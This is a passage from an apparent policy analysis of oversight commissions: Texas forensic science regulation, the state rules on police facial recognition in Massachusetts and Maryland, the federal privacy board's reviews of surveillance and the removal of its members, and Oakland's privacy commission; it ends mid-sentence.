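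The largest change came in 2015, when another Hinojosa bill turned the commission from a mainly advisory body into a regulator. The bill moved the accreditation of crime laboratories to the commission from the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency. Texas courts generally cannot admit analysis from an unaccredited laboratory, so the commission gained control over something every laboratory needs. As passed, the bill also required accredited laboratories to agree to any request for cooperation that the commission makes as part of its duties.

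The 2015 law also required forensic analysts to hold a licence from 1 January 2019. Applicants must have the level of education the commission requires, complete specific coursework, pass an examination and meet proficiency testing requirements. The commission can reprimand analysts for misconduct or suspend or revoke their licences, and an administrative law judge hears contested cases. Some fields, including fingerprint comparison, are exempt, but their examiners can apply for a voluntary licence.

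Legislators used the nomination method again for the committee that advises on licensing. The prosecutors' and defence lawyers' associations each recommend one member, and the commission picks the other seven from a list supplied by the association of laboratory directors. People subject to licensing therefore hold most of the seats, but the committee can only advise.

In 2021 the legislature required the commission to adopt a code of professional responsibility for analysts and laboratory managers. Unlike the federal commission's code, this one could be readily enforced, because Texas already issued licences that it could revoke.

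The most recent addition is a 2025 pilot apprenticeship scheme meant to relieve a shortage of forensic scientists. Huffman wrote the bill with Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat, and a Senate committee approved it by 15 votes to none, according to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Senate Bill SB1620* (2025). The scheme expires on 1 September 2030, as Texas Policy Research notes.

The commission's statute therefore passes the fifth test, durability. It outlasted the 2009 crisis and the 2015 change of governor to Abbott, whose opinion had narrowed the commission's reach. But Texas has had Republican governors throughout, so the commission has never been through a change of governing party like the one that preceded the closure of the federal commission.

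### The bite mark inquiry

In 1987 a Dallas jury convicted Steven Mark Chaney of murdering John Sweek. A forensic dentist, Jim Hales, testified that there was a "one to a million" chance that anyone other than Chaney had made the mark on Sweek's left forearm. A second dentist also testified that Chaney had bitten Sweek. The prosecutor reminded the jurors of the one-in-a-million figure and asked what more they needed, and one juror later said that the bite mark had decided her vote. Chaney spent 28 years in prison.

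In 2015 the Innocence Project asked the commission to audit Texas convictions that rested on bite mark evidence and to call for a moratorium on its use. The commission voted unanimously in August to investigate (Kellner, 2015, *Texas Forensic Science Commission to Investigate Bite Mark Evidence*). Two months later Chaney left prison, after the conviction integrity unit of the Dallas district attorney's office reviewed his case.

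Three scientists and Richard Alpert, the prosecutor, made up the investigating panel. It had no defence lawyer, but it did seek opposing views. In September it decided to ask the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists, to name advisers, according to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2015). It also planned to get a memo from the dentist David Senn on where he agreed and disagreed with the complaint. By November the panel had a list of 33 Texas cases to check.

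The dentists' method assumed that each person's teeth are unique and that skin records them accurately enough to identify the biter. Mary and Peter Bush had tested both assumptions. They compared dental shapes in large populations and found matches. They also pressed the same set of teeth into cadaver skin and got marks that differed "dramatically" depending on the angle and how the body moved. A study by the dentists Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman found that certified examiners did not even reliably agree on whether an injury was a bite mark. Hales had withdrawn his testimony and now thought the mark on Sweek's arm was two or three days old at the time of the killing.

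On 12 February 2016 the commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite mark evidence until researchers had established criteria for its reliability, but it could not impose a ban. Alpert's support mattered because prosecutors would lose the use of this evidence. He called the method too subjective and said, "I am ready to face the absence of it in court", in a newspaper report reposted by Smith Forensic (2016). The dentists' board promised to help find old convictions for review, according to the Innocence Project's *In a Landmark Decision, Texas Forensic Science Commission Issues Moratorium*, a title that overstates the commission's power.

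In March 2016 the dentists' board barred its members from naming a specific person as the source of a bite. They could say only that a person was excluded or not excluded, or that the result was inconclusive. The board had already restricted such testimony in 2015, and experts in Chaney's case attributed much of the 2016 revision to the Pretty and Freeman study, so the commission deserves at most part of the credit.

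The prosecution agreed that Chaney was entitled to relief on every ground, including innocence, and conceded that the bite mark "no longer proves anything". Its own later investigation pointed to two associates of a drug supplier as the likely killers. In *Ex parte Steven Mark Chaney* (2018), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, agreed that new research had discredited nearly all the dentists' testimony and declared Chaney innocent.

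The ruling did not reject bite mark evidence in general. The judges wrote that the general reliability of such comparisons was "not in dispute" in the case, and they thought that a comparison could still rule a suspect out. They distinguished, rather than overruled, a 1990 decision that had accepted the evidence. They granted relief under a 2013 Texas statute that lets prisoners challenge convictions when the science behind them has changed. The Innocence Project's announcement, *Actually Innocent* (2018), nevertheless presented the decision as invalidating bite mark analysis. The commission's recommendation appears only in a footnote, which cites an expert's report.

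The moratorium therefore passed the first test, and Alpert's statement and the Dallas concession show that some prosecutors accepted the reasoning behind it. But it never became a binding rule. No single decision-maker could put it into effect, because each trial judge decides what evidence to admit, so a judge in Texas could still allow a bite mark expert to testify.

### The commission in 2025, and its critics

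The Texas Forensic Science Commission had received 825 cases by the end of November 2025, according to its *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2025). Of these, 409 were complaints and 416 were self-disclosures, in which a laboratory reports its own error. By the end of 2013 it had received two self-disclosures. The commission's control over accreditation and licences probably explains much of the rise, because hiding a mistake can now put them at risk. The commission closes most disclosures without further action. It published four full investigations in the report year, including one of an analyst who had altered a form to avoid extra work or a quality report.

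The commission has seven employees. Its state budget rose from $553,996 in the 2025 fiscal year to $1,031,369 in 2026, partly to pay for the apprenticeships and a new scientific coordinator, and licence fees provide additional money. Opponents also negotiate in its working groups. The firearms group includes examiners, statisticians, a prosecutor and a defence representative. It has approved policies under which a second examiner checks a comparison without knowing the first examiner's result.

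The commission's limited jurisdiction remains a weakness. It cannot examine the part of an autopsy that a medical examiner performs, although autopsies are central to many murder trials, and it dismissed four complaints about autopsies in the latest reporting year. In unaccredited fields and laboratories, it can comment on the science but cannot decide whether anyone was negligent. The law also forbids it to make findings about guilt or innocence, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence. These last two restrictions probably help it survive, because they let it criticise a method without retrying a case.

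The commission's dependence on the governor is harder to defend. In November 2025 five of the nine members were serving past the end of their terms, including the chair, Jeffrey Barnard, and both lawyers. They stay until the governor names a successor, so the governor can replace any of them at any time, as Perry did in 2009. Expired terms have long been common in Texas, and seven members were serving on them in November 2013. Governors have not used them to purge the commission since 2009. Barnard has served since 2011, and both lawyers since 2016. But this restraint is customary, and the statute would not stop a governor who disliked an inquiry from replacing members whose terms had expired.

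## Police facial recognition in Massachusetts and Maryland

Massachusetts and Maryland allow a closer comparison than Texas and the federal government, because both states debated the same technology in the same years. In each, police chiefs and prosecutors disagreed with public defenders and civil liberties groups over when officers may use facial recognition. Massachusetts created a formal commission, whose recommendations have still not become law. Maryland never had a commission, but a state senator brought the opponents together informally, and their talks led to a statute in 2024.

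Police facial recognition software converts a photograph, such as a still from a security camera, into a numerical description of the face. It compares that description with those of stored photographs, often from driver's licences, and returns the closest matches. An officer then decides whether any of them shows the same person. In 2019 NIST found that when software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The most accurate programs showed almost no difference, so both sides in Massachusetts cited the study, according to the *Final Report* (2022) of the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology.

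### The near-ban that the governor refused

In December 2020 the Massachusetts legislature passed a police reform bill that would have ended nearly all police use of facial recognition. Police could still have had the state's driver's licence photographs searched, but only with a warrant. The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 12 and the House by 92 to 67, according to *Massachusetts facial recognition ban bill vote passed police reform* (2020), a copy of a Verge news story on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The House vote fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which gave the governor leverage. Charlie Baker, a Republican, refused to sign the section on facial recognition, CommonWealth Beacon reported. Legislators settled for weaker rules and a commission to study stricter ones.

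Under the compromise, police who want a facial recognition search must send a written request to the State Police, the Registry of Motor Vehicles or the FBI, and normally need a court order. A judge can grant the order if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than the probable cause required for a search warrant. Police need no order to identify a dead person or to act in an emergency. These rules have applied since July 2021, before the commission began to debate improvements to them.

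### The commission and its report

The 2020 law gave the commission 22 seats, and several organisations chose their own delegates. Chief Justice Kimberly Budd turned down the judiciary's seat after her ethics advisers warned that issues before the commission might end up in court. Of the 21 remaining members, five came from policing or prosecution: two police chiefs, a State Police major, a public safety adviser and a district attorney, Michael O'Keefe. Three represented civil rights groups or criminal defendants, among them Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts. The rest were legislators, professors, a retired judge, and delegates from the attorney general's office, the motor vehicle registry and the state bar association. Michael Day and Jamie Eldridge, who chaired the legislature's Judiciary Committee, also chaired the commission.

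The members met eight times between April and December 2021, always online with a public livestream. They had trouble finding out what police were doing. They surveyed 357 local police agencies, and 156 answered. Across all the police and prosecutors' offices that replied, 131 neither used facial recognition nor planned to, and nine were using it. Most of those that had ever used it reported no more than five searches. Apart from the State Police, none of the 14 agencies that answered a second survey had written standards. By the end of the year, the public safety office had not answered an October request for updated figures, though the law required it to share its data.

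The commission made 13 recommendations. The main ones were:

- Police would need a warrant, with probable cause to believe that the person in the image had committed a felony.
- Only the State Police could run a search or ask the FBI to run one.
- In an emergency involving immediate danger of death or serious injury, they could search without a warrant, but a supervisor would have to file a sworn explanation with a court within 48 hours.
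- Police could not use the technology for live surveillance, tracking or reading emotions.
- Prosecutors would tell defendants when the software had identified them, and courts would exclude anything police obtained by breaking the rules.

The members left schools and airports for later. WBUR (2022) reported that fifteen voted for the report, four voted against and two abstained. The statute set no voting threshold, but the result would have met even the two-thirds rule of the federal forensic commission.

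The four dissenters were O'Keefe, the police chiefs William Brooks and Edward Conley, and John Woodward, a professor appointed by the House speaker. The vote record doesn't include their reasons, but they had explained their views during the year. Brooks compared a match to a call to an anonymous tip line. He said detectives check the name, nobody mentions the tip in court, and a wrongful arrest happens only if officers skip the checking. O'Keefe and Woodward pointed out that New York City police had run 22,069 searches in three years with no reported false arrests. But defendants who never learn of a search cannot report that it went wrong, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The commission also heard from Robert Williams, whom police had arrested in front of his wife and young children after a false match.

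The State Police major voted yes. His agency would have gained sole control of the searches, while the chiefs would have needed its help and a warrant for each search. The chiefs' association accepted "reasonable regulations" to detect abuse but objected to these rules. Crockford, whose organisation had campaigned for tight limits since 2019, endorsed a report that let police keep using the technology. The ACLU of Massachusetts called the result a balance between law enforcement interests and civil rights.

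### Three sessions, three stalled bills

The commission's report was due by 31 December 2021 but is dated 14 March 2022. That left the Massachusetts legislature about four and a half months before formal sittings ended on 31 July, in the second year of its two-year session. Bills that don't pass within a session die. The House passed a bill on the subject that year, but the Senate did not finish it.

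In the next session Representatives Orlando Ramos and David Rogers, a former commissioner, filed a new bill. In February 2024 the Judiciary Committee recommended a redraft in a report that Day signed, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2024). The redraft got no further than the House Ways and Means Committee, which reviews the cost of bills and is led by a chair the speaker chooses.

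Ramos and Rogers tried again in 2025. The Judiciary Committee held a hearing in July and approved a third version, H.4640, by 11 votes to none in October, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The bill went to House Ways and Means on 23 October. The Massachusetts Legislature's official history of the bill listed no further action as of 11 August 2026.

By then formal sittings had ended. Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* (2026) lists the major bills still under negotiation, including one on data privacy but not H.4640. New rules let legislators finish a bill after 31 July if the two chambers had appointed negotiators by that date, but neither chamber had passed H.4640, so it did not qualify. It can still pass in an informal sitting before the session ends on 5 January 2027, but a single objection can stop it there. The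 Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reports no recorded votes in either chamber in the last full week of November.

The bills stalled in the Senate in 2022 and in the House in 2024 and 2026. It is harder to tell who stopped them, because a committee that takes no vote leaves no list of opponents. The most likely explanation is that opposition from police chiefs and prosecutors made the bill contentious, and House leaders saw no urgent reason to take it up. Baker can't be the explanation after January 2023, when Maura Healey succeeded him. She had been attorney general in 2022, and her office's delegate had voted for the report. The House has also been willing to restrict police on another issue. In July 2026 it voted 137 to 21 for a law limiting how far local officers can help federal immigration agents.

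### How the Maryland deal came about

Maryland had no statewide rules on police use of facial recognition when the debate over regulating it began there, and police used it heavily. Baltimore's police alone generated 811 match reports in 2022 and 622 in 2023. They had also used the software to monitor protests after Freddie Gray died in 2015 from injuries he suffered in police custody, according to *Maryland General Assembly Warms to Facial Recognition Limits*, a Baltimore Sun story reprinted by Government Technology.

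Charles Sydnor, a Democratic legislator, sought a moratorium in 2017 without success. In 2021 he proposed a task force much like the Massachusetts commission, but his bill failed. Sydnor told the Maryland General Assembly the following year that he had then invited everyone the bill would have seated to work with him and David Moon, a House Democrat. The group had no legal status, no vote and no duty to report. Its 14 members included police, the state prisons department, the prosecutors' association, the public defender's office, a trade group, a software vendor, academic researchers and civil rights advocates. They met online more than ten times in five months.

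The meetings did not produce agreement. When Sydnor and Moon introduced bills in 2022, the State Police and the associations of police chiefs and sheriffs opposed them, while defence lawyers supported them, according to the witness lists in the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*. In 2023 the public defender's office and Microsoft supported the Senate bill, but prosecutors from two large counties opposed it.

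The main dispute was over which crimes would justify a search, Moon told the Baltimore Sun. The 2023 bill began with three categories: violent crime, human trafficking, and ongoing threats to public safety or national security. Amendments expanded the list to 12, adding offences such as stalking and weapon crimes. Jake Parker, a lobbyist for a technology trade group, called the earlier version "a little too restrictive" and said the changes had won his organisation over.

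The Senate passed the 2023 bill unanimously and the House passed an amended version by 121 votes to 9. Negotiators from both chambers agreed on a common text, but the session ended minutes before legislators could give it final approval. Sydnor reintroduced the agreed text in 2024. This time the chiefs and sheriffs supported it as a compromise, in a memo by Popkin, Mansfield and Mehu, *SB 182 Criminal Procedure* (2023), which is misdated by a year. Scott Shellenberger, the Baltimore County prosecutor who had opposed the bill a year earlier, also supported it. The public defender's office called it a first step. The House amended the bill again, a second conference settled the differences, and both chambers passed it unanimously. Governor Wes Moore signed it on 16 May 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Maryland Senate Bill 182* (2024).

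### What the Maryland law requires

Police can use facial recognition in criminal investigations only for crimes listed in the law, and a trained person must check each match. A match can help justify a warrant, but it cannot be the only evidence for one, and prosecutors cannot present it at trial. Prosecutors must tell the defence which systems and databases police searched, and which results led to further investigation. If police break the rules, courts must generally exclude the match and the evidence that came from it.

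Maryland is looser than Massachusetts in one important respect, because its police need no judge's permission to search:

| | Massachusetts law since 2021 | Massachusetts commission, 2022 | Maryland law since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval | Court order, below probable cause | Warrant on probable cause | None |
| Crimes covered | Any | Felonies | A list of serious crimes |
| Who can run a search | State Police, vehicle registry or FBI | State Police, or FBI at their request | Any police agency that follows the rules |
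| Live identification | No specific ban | Banned | Banned |
| Telling defendants | No specific duty | Required | Required |

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, praised Maryland's crime list, disclosure rule and ban on live scanning. He criticised the state for not requiring a warrant or court order, and noted that Massachusetts does.

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2024. The State Police published a model policy that month, and agencies can adopt stricter rules, according to Conduit Street's *New Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), from the Maryland counties' association. Each agency that uses the technology must publish a report every February and complete an audit every October. Only certain officials, such as the attorney general and the public defender, can demand the audit results. Anyone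 can sue to make an agency comply.

From its first day, the law required someone who had completed state training to check each match, but it gave the prisons department until 30 June 2026 to create the course. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services noted the mismatch in its *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) and budgeted for training in the first year, at an estimated cost of $442,966. By the law's second anniversary, in October 2026, all its starting deadlines had passed. On the five tests, the law is in force but not yet durable, since Moore is still governor.

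### Who stayed outside

The public defender's office and a coalition of local activists supported Maryland's facial recognition bill, but the best-known civil rights groups did not. The Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) therefore overstates the consensus when it credits the bill to an agreement among police, industry and civil rights organisations.

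The ACLU of Maryland opposes any police use of facial recognition. After the law passed, it asked the State Police for stricter terms in the model policy, including a ban on arrests based on a match followed by a photo line-up, The Baltimore Banner reported. A false match usually looks a lot like the real suspect, so a witness may pick the wrong person in good faith, and the line-up then adds little independent evidence. The ACLU also wanted agencies to avoid Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet.

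The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, also preferred a ban. In its testimony it counted six people nationwide, all of them Black, whom police had falsely accused after using the software. It argued that even perfectly accurate software would worsen discrimination, because police already watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. But it called the bill's aims a step in the right direction and named the changes it wanted.

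The Fund's most persuasive objections were to the bill's exceptions. The bill protected people at demonstrations unless police reasonably suspected them of a crime, but it did not say which crimes, so an officer could search for a protester suspected only of loitering. Another clause allowed "otherwise legitimate activity unrelated to a criminal investigation", which could cover many uses. The Fund also asked for independent tests showing at least 98% accuracy for every demographic group, and for yearly figures on false matches and the race of people searched. The Innocence Project asked for amendments too.

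These groups lost little by refusing to sign, because they could accept a ban on live scanning as progress and keep campaigning for more, much as privacy groups did after leaving the federal talks on commercial facial recognition in 2015. Sydnor did not object, since he regarded the state law as a minimum that cities could exceed.

### Why only Maryland passed a law

The ACLU and the public defender supported the Massachusetts report, but the police chiefs and the district attorneys' association did not. In Maryland, the chiefs and prosecutors signed on while the ACLU stayed out. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a legislature will act without the main civil liberties groups more readily than without the police. A commission can outvote its police members, as the one in Massachusetts did, but the outvoted side can still win if the legislature doesn't act, unless the bill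 is a priority for legislative leaders.

If the two sides in Massachusetts don't agree on a new law, the 2020 compromise stays in force, and both can live with it. Police can search with a court order, so civil liberties groups already have a judge involved. The commission's bill would make searches harder and give police chiefs nothing in return. The 2020 law also has no expiration date that would force the sides to renegotiate.

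A deal should have been harder to reach in Maryland, because without one police could use facial recognition however they liked. They resisted for two years. But by 2024 both chambers had passed a version by huge margins, so some law was very likely, and the agreed text was less strict than the sponsors' first proposal. Prosecutors were also starting to lose cases because there were no rules. A public defender told legislators that at least three Baltimore prosecutions, one for rape, had collapsed within a year because police had not properly disclosed their use of the software. The law also required some things that police said they already did. Baltimore's department, for example, said it never treated a match alone as probable cause.

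Ramos and Rogers have been as persistent as Sydnor, so persistence alone does not explain the states' different results. Sydnor and Moon kept revising their bill until the police chiefs accepted it, while the Massachusetts sponsors were carrying out a finished report and had less room to compromise. Moon was also the House majority leader by 2024, which must have helped on the floor. In Massachusetts, Day could get the bill out of his own committee but not the next one.

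Maryland's legislative calendar also helped. The legislature meets for 90 days each year, so a bill that ran out of time in April 2023 returned the following January with the same sponsors and negotiators, who still remembered the deal. In Massachusetts, the 2024 and 2025 bills each took about a year to leave their first committee. Sponsors of a failed bill there must wait for a new two-year session, and the next one starts in January 2027. A narrower Massachusetts bill might do better. If it kept the 2020 court-order requirement and added only a duty to tell defendants and a ban on live tracking, it would require little of police chiefs that Maryland's police have not already accepted.

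## The federal privacy board and Oakland's privacy commission

The Massachusetts commission disbanded after one report, so it could not check what police did next or examine the next tool they wanted to buy. A standing body can do both, as the Texas commission does for crime laboratories. Two other standing bodies review surveillance, though they can only advise. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines the US government's counterterrorism programmes, and the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, examines the tools its city wants to use.

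The federal privacy board and Oakland's privacy commission are looser examples of commissions of opposing stakeholders, because neither reserves a seat for the agencies it reviews. On the federal board, the opposing sides are nominees from the two main political parties. In Oakland, the police come before the commission to defend their requests.

### How the federal board became independent

The federal privacy board exists because of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which investigated how the government had missed the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its 2004 report, the commission urged agencies to share far more intelligence and called for a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties. Congress set up the board that year as a White House office whose members the president could dismiss at will. In 2007 Lanny Davis, a Democratic member, resigned after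 the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress.

Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party, and the president must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing members from outside the president's own party. The 2007 law also deleted the statement that members served at the president's "pleasure", according to *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), a Just Security interview with a former member. But Congress did not add a requirement that the president have a reason to remove them, an omission that became very important in 2025.

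The new board had no members for more than four years. The Senate confirmed the first four in August 2012. David Medine, the first full-time chair, started in May 2013, days before newspapers published the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA).

The board was well equipped to investigate them. Its members hold security clearances, and federal agencies must give them the records they need, including classified ones. If a person or company outside the government refuses, the board can ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. Few of the commissions described so far had similar access. In Massachusetts, for example, fewer than half of the police agencies answered the commission's survey.

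### The report on telephone records

The first leaked document concerned Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask a secret court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The NSA had used it to collect the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all telephone calls in the United States every day, but not their content. The board published its report on this programme on 23 January 2014, according to Medine's testimony to a House committee twelve days later (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The Senate Judiciary Committee (2014) held its own hearing on 12 February.

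Medine, Patricia Wald and James Dempsey, the three members appointed from the Democratic side, concluded that the programme had no adequate basis in the statute and should end. They reasoned that everyone's records could not all be relevant to an investigation, and that the law had given the power to the FBI rather than the NSA. They also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome.

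The two Republicans, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the legal question belonged to the courts, whose judges had repeatedly approved the programme. They also argued that foiled plots were too narrow a test, because the records could help investigators rule out a domestic link or see a threat more clearly. The majority had the stronger reading of the statute, and a federal appeals court agreed with it in May 2015. The board could not settle from the classified files whether the programme was worth keeping as insurance, because that was a matter of judgment.

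Despite their 3–2 split, all five members wanted the government to make four changes immediately. It would keep the records for three years instead of five, and analysts would follow a suspect's calls out to two links instead of three. The court would review the NSA's reasons for choosing each phone number, and analysts would need such a reason before searching the results of earlier queries. The majority wanted these changes to manage the programme until it closed, while Brand and Cook wanted them for a programme that would continue.

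### What reached the law

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. It stopped the NSA from collecting telephone records in bulk and left them with the telephone companies, which had to search them when the surveillance court approved a specific request. It also created a panel of outside lawyers who could argue against the government before the court, another idea the board had supported.

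The board's reports on telephone records and on Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, made 22 recommendations. Two years later, PCLOB's *Assessment Report* found that nine had not been fully carried out. Lawfare reported that the other 13 had taken full effect through Congress or the executive branch, and that the new act alone accounted for six of the 12 on telephone records. This is a high rate for an advisory body, although the board itself assessed the response to its advice.

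The board was one of several causes of the act. Snowden's leaks had already angered the public, and a separate review group appointed by President Obama had recommended in December 2013 that the government stop storing the records itself. Obama adopted some limits on searches six days before the board published its report, after its members had briefed him. Members of Congress later called the report "instrumental" in a court brief published by the Brennan Center, though they wanted to protect the board and so had a reason to be generous. Still, the report gave legislators something that neither the leaks nor a court ruling quite could, a detailed public account of a secret programme written by people who had read the classified files.

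The timing also helped, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015 and the agencies used it for much more than bulk collection. Senators who wanted to renew it unchanged could not find enough votes, and the power lapsed for about a day before the Senate passed the compromise. The deadline pushed both sides to compromise because supporters of surveillance could lose the entire section, while opponents could not be sure that a later Congress would offer them as much.

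The end of bulk collection passes the fifth test, durability. It survived the change of president in 2017, and the NSA gave up the narrower replacement programme by 2019. The broad form of Section 215 expired in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew it.

### The report on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been a harder problem. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, often from American technology companies. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the agencies collect the American's messages too. FBI agents can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address. Critics call this a back door around the warrant requirement, and Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government spy on Americans.

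In July 2014 all five board members agreed that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, but said that the searches for Americans came close to the constitutional limit. They made ten recommendations. One would require NSA and CIA analysts to write down facts showing that a search for an American was likely to produce foreign intelligence, and the agencies added this to their procedures. Medine and Wald also wanted to require a judge's approval, but the other three members did not join them.

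By 2023 the board had new members, and three of the five, all Democrats, recommended requiring a judge's approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. The two Republicans objected. In April 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years without it.

| What members recommended | Support on the board | What happened |
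|---|---|---|
| End bulk collection of telephone records | 3–2 in 2014 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 |
| Four immediate limits on the telephone programme | All five in 2014 | Partly adopted, then overtaken by the act |
| A written reason before the NSA or CIA searches for an American | All five in 2014 | Agency procedures |
| A judge's approval before searches for Americans | Two of five in 2014, three of five in 2023 | Not enacted; House vote tied in 2024 |

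The lack of unanimity mattered little in the first row, where a bare majority got its way because events and an expiry date favored the same outcome. On the issue in the last row, the board's Republican and Democratic members have never agreed on a position, and neither have those in Congress.

### The removals of 2025

President Trump took office for a second time on 20 January 2025. The next day the White House personnel office emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the board's three Democrats, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House dismissed them. It also dismissed the third Democrat, who did not sue.

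That left only Beth Williams, a Republican with a part-time seat, on a board that needs three members to do business. LeBlanc told Just Security that Williams could speak as an individual but could not issue reports for the board. The projects that stopped included an investigation of facial recognition at airports, which was the furthest along; an investigation of how the FBI uses publicly available information; and a new study of Section 702 for the renewal due in 2026.

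LeBlanc also warned of harm abroad. European companies can send personal data to the United States under an agreement that depends partly on American oversight of surveillance. US negotiators had often cited the board as proof of that oversight, but it is much weaker proof if a president can dismiss members because of their party.

Unlike the forensic science commission, the privacy board has a permanent statute, so only Congress could close it. But the president stopped its work without changing the statute by removing enough members to leave it without a quorum. The party limit, which was meant to keep the board balanced, made it easier to tell which members to remove. The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, but because of resignations and expired terms rather than dismissals.

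### The case in court

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful and ordered the administration to stop treating the two as removed. Counting Williams, this would have restored the quorum. On 1 July three appeals judges suspended the order while the case continued. According to The Washington Times (2025), the judges reasoned that a president should not have to keep subordinates he does not want. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), said the case depended on whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members, so the dispute came back to the sentence missing from the 2007 law.

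In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court ruled for the president on 29 June 2026. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarised the decision as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

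The privacy board's members can still make a narrow argument that the board does not exercise the president's power at all, because it investigates and advises, whereas the Federal Trade Commission sues companies and writes rules. But they must also persuade the court that Congress meant to protect them when it deleted one phrase without replacing it. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges on 13 November to side with the members and warned that the outcome could affect other agencies. Four days later, a panel of the same court heard argument about the president's removal of members of two small boards, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. The privacy board was very probably one of them.

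Even if the plaintiffs won, the board would no longer have enough members to work. Under Walton's order, one of the two plaintiffs could stay only until 29 January 2026 at the latest, so at most one of them can return. With Williams, the board would have two members, and the president would still need to nominate a third and the Senate to confirm the nominee.

### Section 702 comes up for renewal

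Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and the board, with Williams as its only member, could not issue a report on it. That month, a group of legislators from both parties refused to renew Section 702 unless the FBI had to get a probable-cause warrant before reading Americans' messages. Congress extended the deadline by ten days. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, presented the delay as a gain for reformers. Congress later extended the deadline again, to 12 June, and Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, urged legislators to accept nothing less than a warrant requirement.

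They got nothing, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the last attempts at renewal failed before the House left for a recess, even though the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the power. ABC News' *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) reported that senators had let the power lapse over concerns about Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist whom the president had made acting director of national intelligence. Those concerns explain why senators who usually support surveillance hesitated, and the warrant dispute explains why supporters of renewal could not replace those senators' votes with reformers' votes.

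The expiry date resembled the one in 2015, but this time only one side feared it. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, celebrated the lapse on EFF's behalf. Groups that think this way preferred a lapse to a renewal without reform, so they had little reason to compromise. The lapse was also less abrupt for the other side than it sounds. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a debate over what a lapse really means, and collection that the surveillance court has already approved can generally continue until the approval ends.

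After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, the positions shifted again. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to revive the power by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to settle the matter in 2026, because he expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until the next year. Supporters therefore now had to act before the session ended, while reformers could expect more by waiting. The power was still lapsed in mid-November.

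A working board would probably not have changed this result. Its 2023 report favoured requiring a judge's approval, and Congress still renewed Section 702 without that requirement. Congress had also renewed it for six years in January 2018, when the board had no quorum. But the 2026 debate lacked a public account of how the agencies had used Section 702 since 2024, from people in both parties who had access to the files.

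### Oakland's surveillance centre and the ordinance

Oakland's privacy commission grew out of protests against the Domain Awareness Center, a control room the city was building in 2013 to combine feeds from cameras, gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers. The centre had started as a federally funded security project for the port, and city staff had extended it to the whole of Oakland. After the Snowden leaks, residents packed council meetings to oppose it. In March 2014 the council split evenly on whether to limit the centre to the port, and Mayor Jean Quan broke the tie in favour of the limit. A citizens' committee then wrote a privacy policy for the project, and its members pressed for a permanent body. The Privacy Advisory Commission started work in 2016.

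The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November lists nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large council member, and one for the mayor. Each politician therefore picks one commissioner. This gives the council a stake in the commission, but a seat stays empty if a politician does not fill it. The seats for Districts 1 and 5 were vacant in both September and November 2025.

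The commission's real influence comes from an ordinance that the council passed in 2018. Before a city department can seek money for a surveillance tool, buy it, or use it in a new way, it has to take these steps:

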